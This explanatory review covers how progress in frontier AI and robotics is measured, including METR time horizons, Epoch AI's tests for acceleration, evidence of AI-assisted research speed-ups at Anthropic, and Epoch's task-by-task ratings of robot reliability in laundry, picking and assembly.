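# Rates of progress and deployment in AI and robotics: evidence on acceleration and forecast failure

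## What progress, acceleration and deployment mean for AI and robots

Artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics are separate fields that increasingly share methods. The best-known AI systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose language and multimodal models of their time. They work with text, images and software. A robot model is an AI model trained specifically to control robots. Michael makes this distinction and asks whether progress in frontier models carries over to machines that handle physical objects.

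Two questions are central to research on the pace of AI and robotics. The first is whether the two technologies speed each other up. Better AI might help engineers build simulations or train robot models, and better robots might take over physical work on which AI depends, such as constructing data centres. This would be a feedback loop, in which progress in a technology speeds up its own further progress, directly or through another technology. The second question is why forecasts of deployment miss. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks distinguishes the time it takes for a research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration, for hype to spread, for a finished product to reach mass adoption, and for a widely used technology to reshape an economy. He thinks people make bad predictions by jumping from one of these time scales to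 another.

### Capability, reliability, deployment and economic effect

A video of a robot folding a shirt once is evidence of capability, which means what a system can do at least some of the time under test conditions. The video doesn't show how many takes failed. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot performance for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe most robot demonstrations as short and heavily edited clips. A clip may also leave out a human controlling the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation and can look the same on film as a robot working alone. New Atlas recalls that journalists and researchers questioned how far Tesla's 2024 demonstrations of its humanoid robot, Optimus, relied on controlled or assisted conditions.

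Suppose the robot folds 95% of the shirts in a test. That figure is a first estimate of its reliability, meaning the share of attempts that succeed over many attempts in the conditions of use. The less the test resembles those conditions, the worse the estimate. Physical Intelligence, a developer of robot models, reports that its own system succeeds 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts and 75% of the time on harder items such as jeans, according to Rivière and Denain. On a pile split evenly between the two groups, the same robot would succeed 85% of the time.

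Long jobs are harder still, because errors compound. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reports in *北加華人新創推出「洗衣服」AI機器人 會洗衣、烘乾、折毛巾* that, by the start-up DYNA Robotics' count, one cycle of washing, drying and folding takes 79 operations and 13 decisions. If each operation independently succeeded 99% of the time and the robot could not recover from mistakes, it would finish all 79 in about 45% of cycles. At 99.9% per operation, it would finish them in about 92%. The ability to recover would raise these rates considerably, which is why DYNA stresses that its robot can try again when a button press fails.

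In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" more broadly, for software agents that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, all of which they treat as independent of raw capability. For a task with success rate p, they measure consistency as (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The same measure can be applied to laundry robots. Suppose two robots each fold 95% of a pile. One fails only on hooded sweaters, and fails on every one, so it scores 1 for consistency and a worker can set the sweaters aside. The other spoils one garment in twenty at random, so it scores 0.81 and a worker has to check the whole pile.

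Deployment means regular use for real work or by paying customers, rather than a demonstration or a pilot. A deployed robot can still need human help. In an account published by its partner Physical Intelligence (2026), Weave describes robots that fold customers' clothes at a San Francisco laundromat, with remote specialists stepping in when a fold goes wrong. Weave tracks the share of time the robots work autonomously and the number of interventions per load. *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026) describes the same kind of remote help for Weave's home robot, which costs roughly $8,000. Deployment also doesn't require broad capability. Rivière and Denain point out that cleaning and lawn-mowing robots are everywhere although they can do very little.

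The economic effect is a change in output, prices, wages or employment, and it depends on more than the success rate. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* covers a robot by the French start-up Gobano, which the company says worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate. Its throughput was 68% of a human worker's, so in 18 hours it could fold about as many towels as a person folds in 12, which is more than that person folds in an eight-hour day. Whether laundry employment changes depends on the price of the robot, how many laundries buy it, and whether cheaper folding brings in more washing. It also depends on how much human help the robot needs. In World Journal's account, DYNA's team says that a robot that constantly needs someone to load, reset or correct it has merely created another job, robot babysitter.

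### Exponential growth and acceleration

Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. A quantity that starts at Q₀ and has a constant doubling time T grows exponentially at a constant rate, reaching Q₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress, which for a quantity that grows exponentially means that T gets shorter. The table compares a quantity that doubles every 12 months with one whose doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 after the second year.

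| Year | Doubling time stays at 12 months | Doubling time falls to 6 months after year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 |

The steady quantity doubles every year. It grows by 1 in the first year, then by 2, 4 and 8, so on an ordinary chart it curves sharply upward. People often call that curve acceleration, although the growth rate is constant. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the same growth is a straight line. The other quantity doubles in each of the first two years and quadruples in each of the next two, so its line on the logarithmic chart bends upward after year two.

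Acceleration can be hard to see in a chart of real data. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* plots the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on a logarithmic chart, and the line looks fairly straight. Yet the yearly growth factor rose from 3.2 in 2024 to 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in the first part of 2026, so the doubling time fell from about 7 months to 5.4 and then 4.

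Todd's explanation shows that the growth rate of a combined figure can rise even when none of its parts is growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of three to four a year and Anthropic's by a factor of ten. If both continued at those rates, Anthropic would make up more of the total each year, and the total's annual growth would move towards a factor of ten.

### Why the choice of scale matters

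Test scores, unlike revenue, often have no natural unit, so the same improvement can look like a slowdown, a steady advance or an acceleration, depending on the scale used.

Success rates can make steady progress look like a slowdown because they cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a folding robot halves its failure rate every year, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Its success rate rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so a chart of it flattens as the yearly gain shrinks from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, even though failures keep halving. In *More on progress in image recognition*, Constantin (2017) withdrew an earlier judgement that progress in that field was slow, which was based on shrinking gains in accuracy. On this view, the better measure is the negative logarithm of the error rate, which rises in a straight line when errors fall by the same proportion each year.

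Engineers use the same scale when they call 99% reliability two nines and 99.9% three nines. Brooks's rule of thumb is that robot technologies need ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before they work 99.9% of the time, and ten more years for every further nine. If he is right, the failure rate falls tenfold per decade after that point. A chart of success rates would show almost no change over those later decades, but the difference is very large for an operator who has to pay for each failure.

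Benchmarks are the standard sets of test tasks on which developers compare AI models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark score can show which model is probably better, but not how much better. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years lie on a straight line, while their squares curve upward and their square roots curve downward, yet all three versions rank the models identically. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* concludes that speed-ups and turning points on such a chart mean little unless the scores have natural units. Even a meaningful unit may not be the one a reader wants. A rating based on the chance of beating an opponent has such a unit, but a rise in that chance from 50% to 73% to 88% on a mathematics test does not represent equal steps in mathematical ability.

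This objection still allows some tests for acceleration, but their results depend on the scale used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fitting. One of its measures is the logarithm of the time horizon. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. On this logarithmic scale, a straight line represents a constant doubling time, so only an upward bend counts as acceleration. On a scale of plain hours, steady doubling would also bend upward.

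### How a learning robot works

Most factory robots do not learn. Rivière and Denain give the example of a FANUC arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An engineer programs its movement for that specific task, and the factory keeps its surroundings the same. Rivière and Denain reserve the word "autonomous" for robots that perceive their environment, make decisions and act without human control, which excludes the large majority of industrial robots now in use. A scripted arm can be very reliable at its one task, but it has no transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. It cannot handle cloth because, according to Popular Science, a towel stretches, wrinkles and flops over on itself, while a car door keeps its shape.

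Robots that can cope with such variation usually use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works on these and related systems. At the start of each cycle, one or more cameras supply images, and sensors in the joints supply the current position of the arms. A vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, then processes the images together with an instruction such as "fold the shirt". This model is usually fairly small. Michael cites as examples Physical Intelligence's π0, which builds on an open model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and Helix, by the humanoid maker Figure, which uses one with 7 billion.

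An action component turns the result into movement. Some models generate movements as a sequence of symbols, much as a chatbot generates words. Others start from random numbers and refine them over several passes into a smooth path. Recent models for handling objects usually produce a chunk, a short series of future actions, because planning one action at a time lets small errors build up. The model is a policy, written π(A | o), that assigns probabilities to the possible chunks A given an observation o, which consists of the images, the instruction and the joint positions. Motor controllers then carry out the chosen chunk, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats. Most of these models use only the current observation, so they keep no record of what the robot did a minute earlier.

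A large model may compute only a few times a second, while smooth motion needs tens of commands a second. One solution is to run the model's parts at different speeds. In GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots by the chipmaker NVIDIA, the vision-language part runs 10 times a second and the action part issues 120 commands a second. The model computes a chunk of 16 actions in about 64 milliseconds, and those actions take about 133 milliseconds to carry out, which leaves time to prepare the next chunk. If the computation took longer than the movement, the robot would stop at the end of every chunk. Walking humanoids need even faster control. Michael describes separate motion-control models that send commands to the joints hundreds to thousands of times a second to keep the robot upright.

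### Where the training data come from

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet. Robot developers have no comparable stock of recorded movements, so they have to produce much of their data themselves. The basic method is teleoperation. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's designer explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and developers then train a model on the recordings. These recordings come from a real robot and contain both camera footage and the commands sent to the robot, but they are slow to make. Kadam and Parsa put the training data of π0 at about 10,000 hours, roughly five years of full-time work for one operator. Developers usually train on a broad collection of this kind first and then fine-tune the model on the target task, which may take much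 less data. Physical Intelligence reports under nine hours of task-specific data for most of one set of difficult household tasks.

*Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026), a survey of datasets, uses the term "data engine" for a system that keeps generating or transforming training data. The survey covers two alternatives to collecting demonstrations through special hardware. One is simulation, in which software generates movements in a virtual environment. GR00T N1 used 780,000 simulated trajectories, and a later model, Qwen-VLA, used 7.2 million. Some physics, such as friction, is hard to reproduce in simulation, and Michael writes that laboratories usually still add real-world data for tasks with a lot of contact, such as handling delicate objects.

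The other alternative is video of people at work, such as the 20,000 hours of first-person footage NVIDIA used for GR00T N1.7. The video might show a hand folding a sleeve, but it contains no motor commands, and a human hand differs from a robot's gripper. Some researchers therefore train a model to infer a compact code for the movement in a clip, then a small decoder to translate that code into actions for a particular robot.

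Robots in use can add to the supply of training data. Kadam and Parsa describe methods that learn from a robot's own attempts, including the failures, by labelling how good each attempt or action was. Physical Intelligence's partner Ultra, whose robots pack orders in customers' warehouses, says that human interventions generate data for the next version of the model. Deployment could therefore improve the capabilities that further deployment depends on. The strength of this feedback loop depends on how much each additional hour of data improves a robot model. Researchers try to describe this with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate performance to the amount of data, computation or model size.

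## Trend measurements: whether AI capabilities have sped up

Most attempts to measure whether AI progress has sped up concern frontier models, and most of the tests involve software or mathematics. The best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is measured in the time a skilled human needs for a task, so a doubling has a clearer meaning than ten extra points on a benchmark. Researchers can also compare doubling times across periods and across kinds of work, from programming to driving.

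### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts by measuring how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks in software and research. Of these, 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. Software scores every attempt.

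Professionals with an average of about five years of experience made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so successes that took one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, with software that lets it use tools. The researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

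p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's length. The fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average β of about 0.6 for these tasks, which means each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon and this β would succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues measured a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

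The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

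The human times come from people new to the project, so the tasks look longer than they would be for an insider. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers did. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

### Doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024

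GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240). In January 2026 METR introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and compared the two sets over three periods.

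| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the 1.1 figure for the whole period uses the old estimates for those models. Steady growth since 2019 would give roughly the same doubling time in every row. The fall from 196 to 89 days suggests that growth sped up by a factor of about two, although the last row covers few models and has no confidence interval.

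The choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference between the columns. The new task set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

Another problem is that equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon under four minutes, and Claude 3.7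 Sonnet, at about an hour, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up after 2023.

It does not explain the pace after that. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, a doubling time of about three and a half months. Nearly all of this growth came above the easy stretch.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task is really half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves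 and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

### Why METR calls the highest values unreliable

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 1.1 set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human completion times for only five of them. *How to game the METR plot* had already criticized the original set for having just 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 stood. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger set was "nearly saturated". On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, it also warned that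 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Near this ceiling, small statistical choices have large effects. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on high values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older models.

METR (2026) then tested what else depended on the fit, using Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours. Changing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered the horizon to nine hours, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to allow for a few failures on easy tasks and so dropped faster on long ones. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowered the horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public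 machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Other reasonable curves gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the choice of tasks often adds uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction.

An error of that size hardly changes the trend over the seven years between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but over six months it can make an acceleration appear or hide a real one. Even with a four-month doubling time, growth over six months is only 2.8-fold.

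METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which in itself means a steady rate of growth. Models did worse where success required judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, they produced none that the researchers considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

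### Epoch AI's comparison of four measures

The most systematic test for acceleration uses more than the time horizon. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

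Epoch built the mathematics index by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. A model's chance of answering correctly depends on the gap between the two, so the index can compare models that took different tests.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the measure, t is time, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | What it implies about the rate of progress |
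|---|---|
| Straight line: a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | Constant, or one change at a date the data determine |
| Line with a logarithmic term: a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic: a + bt + ct² | Rises by equal amounts each year |
| Power law: a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
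| Exponential: a + be^(ct) | Rises by equal proportions each year |
| Hyperbola: a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so an exponential curve on that measure would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, whether or not it describes the trend. Epoch therefore judged the curves by their predictions, mainly by the error over the following six months. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later values, then added one more data point and repeated this. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in values for the days between record-setting models, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

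Three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the other rising curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. It is therefore unclear whether progress sped up once and then held a steady rate, as two straight lines imply, or is still speeding up, as an exponential or a hyperbola implies.

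On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's conditions may explain this, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Recent training has not focused on this kind of work. The result is weak evidence in any case, because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

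Epoch's main caveat is that the three accelerating measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers have deliberately targeted both fields, and they can use those checks in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method is harder to apply to a task such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm. The acceleration may therefore be smaller or absent in such work, and METR's results on judgement are consistent with that.

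### Whether progress sped up again in 2026

The latest ECI figures favour a single speed-up followed by a steady rate. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rate has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the two rates imply doubling times of about 4.3 and 3.7 months. The gap is small and comes from two versions of the index, so it is at most weak evidence of further acceleration.

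Stronger evidence for a second speed-up comes from inside Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks before publishing their findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader judgement that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. That baseline already includes about a year of reasoning models, so this cannot simply be the same speed-up that Epoch found. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with research.

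The case for acceleration rests partly on models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that with public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Adding the newest ones raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier.

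The confidence interval lies well above 1, so an acceleration on Anthropic's index is fairly well supported. It is less clear whether the whole field sped up. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the best models. A company that starts behind and catches up has to improve faster than the leader, even if the leader's pace never changes. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

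Outsiders also cannot verify much of the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and notes that critics question METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation.

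Records of real work offer a check on the benchmarks. Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's agents improved quickly on longer tasks over a similar period. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Their October rate on the longer tasks exceeded their March rate on tasks half as long, so the task length at which they succeeded 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

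These results are compatible with Naam's if the curve of success against task length has become flatter. Moving from the shorter group of tasks to the longer one cut the odds of success by half in March and by a little over a third in October. A flatter curve means large gains on long tasks and smaller ones at the 80% success level, the level that matters to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. OpenAI warns that its employees may also have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

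### From software to computer use and driving

All of this evidence concerns work on a computer. In July 2025 METR tested whether the same trend held in other domains, using nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's driving system. METR mostly used published scores rather than rerunning the models. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. It describes the individual results as noisy.

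In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For computer use, where a model operates websites and programs as a person would, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, so computer use trailed by a roughly constant delay. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling, which agrees with METR's estimate of about two years. Poor mouse control may be part of the reason for the gap. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures sampled, often after the model had planned the right steps.

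METR reported a trend for only one physical system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which drives under human supervision. The trend was about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling roughly every 20 months.

METR calculated this figure differently. It took the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the system stops driving and the human takes over, from a website that collects drivers' reports and tracking-app data. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied the average time by ln 2, or about 0.69, because a system that fails at a constant rate has a 50% chance of failing within that fraction of its average time between failures. An average of 60 minutes between disengagements gives a horizon of about 42 minutes.

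The result is closer to a measure of reliability than to the software horizon. A long programming task can be hard because each fix exposes a new problem. An hour of driving is more like a series of short tasks, any of which can go wrong, so the driving horizon doubles when the failure rate halves. If the failure rate halved every 20 months, it would fall tenfold in about five and a half years. That is slower than progress on software benchmarks but faster than Brooks's rule of thumb of ten years for each additional nine of reliability.

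One driving system is weak evidence about physical AI in general. Drivers may have used the system mainly where they expected it to work well, which would make it look more reliable than it is. METR thought the robotaxi company Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the necessary data. METR listed collecting detailed robot-arm results from RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, as future work.

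If such a difference in rates lasted, it would soon outweigh any difference in starting points. The table shows how much a horizon would grow in five years at several of the measured doubling times.

| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's software tasks since 2024) | 20.5 | about 1.5 million times |
| 4 months (a typical recent estimate for software) | 15 | about 33,000 times |
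| 196 days (METR's software tasks since 2019) | 9.3 | about 640 times |
| 20 months (Tesla's driving system) | 3 | 8 times |

If the software horizon doubled every 4 months and the driving horizon every 20, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of about 4,000 in five years. The software rows also differ greatly from one another. Measuring the trend from 2024 rather than 2019 multiplies the projected five-year growth by more than 2,000, so a long projection depends heavily on whether the recent pace continues.

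## Task-by-task assessments: what autonomous robots can do

METR found a trend for only one physical system, Tesla's driving software, and had nothing comparable for robots that handle objects. The most useful evidence about those robots comes from assessments of individual tasks. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain chose 14 tasks in industry, households and navigation and judged how far the best available robot had progressed on each.

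### How Epoch AI rated 14 tasks

They looked for tasks that matter economically and that use skills other work also needs. A task also had to have enough demonstrations or deployments behind it to allow a judgement. That last condition probably flatters robots, because it leaves out work that nobody has tried to automate. The assessment covers reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and puts each task at one of five stages:

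- **Early research:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in the laboratory:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in the laboratory:** robots have shown most of the necessary skills in controlled conditions, with reasonable reliability.
- **Pilot:** robots do the task in the real world, but in few places or under narrow conditions.
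- **Production:** robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

| Task | Stage | Evidence in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place varied items | Production | Amazon's Vulcan arm handles books, bottles and bags of sweets |
| Navigate underwater | Production | Several autonomous vehicles inspect pipes and seabeds commercially |
| Transport a person inside a large building | Pilot | Wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport |
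| Deliver food | Pilot | Wheeled robots, four-legged robots and drones serve small zones |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in the laboratory | Figure's humanoid was about 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the laboratory | Robots fold towels, T-shirts and jeans, some of them in new places |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the laboratory | Physical Intelligence's robots tidy unfamiliar homes, often after failed first tries |
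| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits | Robots plug in connectors that are easy to reach |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits | Robots insert keys and earphones, three to five times slower than people |
| Water plants | Significant limits | A humanoid pours water, some of it onto leaves and the floor |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots load dishwashers or wipe counters, but none does the whole job |
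| Take out the trash | Significant limits | Robots carry a bag, but none has lifted it from an indoor bin or closed it |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Robots grill meat or make a sandwich, but none has made a salad |

The ratings depend partly on how the assessors defined each task. Their cooking task requires a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, while their underwater task requires no handling of objects. Cooking would have ranked higher if they had asked only for grilled meat. They also rated each task by the best robot for it, so the table does not show the range of tasks any one robot can do.

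### Reliability in picking, laundry, insertion and assembly

Warehouse picking is the only object-handling task in the table that has reached production. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put its reliability above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan robot works at close to human speed and calls a person for items it cannot handle. Amazon keeps people out of the robot's work area, and its arm has a very limited range of movement. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes, needs an employee to bring it to the right container.

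In laundry, reliability depends on how much the items vary. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 nearly identical napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a 99.4% success rate (about five failures). In a commercial laundry, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 similarly uniform towels in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Clothes vary more. Physical Intelligence's robot succeeds 95% of the time on T-shirts but 75% on jeans, and it takes about twenty times as long as a person to fold a T-shirt that starts inside out.

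The figures for insertion vary just as widely. One research robot inserted four types of rigid connector, including USB and HDMI, with 100% success, but took 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for connectors on flexible cables, which are harder to insert because the cables twist and sag. A ByteDance model threads shoelaces through eyelets with 83% success. Physical Intelligence averaged about 52% success on a set of difficult tasks that included turning a key in a lock. Neither the shoelace robot nor the key robot has been shown to work on shoes or locks outside its training data.

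No robot has attempted the whole task of furniture assembly, so there is no success rate to report. To pass, a robot would have to build an unfamiliar piece comparable to an IKEA dressing table, taking at most four times as long as a person. The closest attempt is by a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, which holds planks in position, but a person puts in all the screws. The robot handles only one type of plank, and the last plank has special handles to make it easier to grip.

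### Why navigation is easier, and why transfer matters more than speed

All three navigation tasks have reached at least the pilot stage. Navigation tolerates larger errors than manipulation. A robot can correct a 10-centimetre error as it crosses a room, but the same error when reaching for a glass would make it miss the glass or knock it over. Navigation also involves no contact forces, so skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world.

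A mistake in handling an object can also spoil later steps. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which describes a system for household robots, gives the example of a robot that recovers from a failed grasp but holds the object at an angle that prevents it from putting the object down properly. The researchers tested recovery on a real robot that made pour-over coffee. When the robot failed at either of two steps with the filter, simply trying again worked in 14% of trials for one step and 8% for the other. Adding a component that used the history of the failed attempt raised these rates to 94% and 82%.

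Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That makes up for a robot being 2.5 times slower than a person on an eight-hour shift, but Figure's package sorter is slower than that and would do in 20 hours what a person does in five. Speed still matters in a warehouse, though a company can compensate by running more robots if they are cheap enough. It matters less at home, where a robot can take all afternoon to fold laundry while its owner is out.

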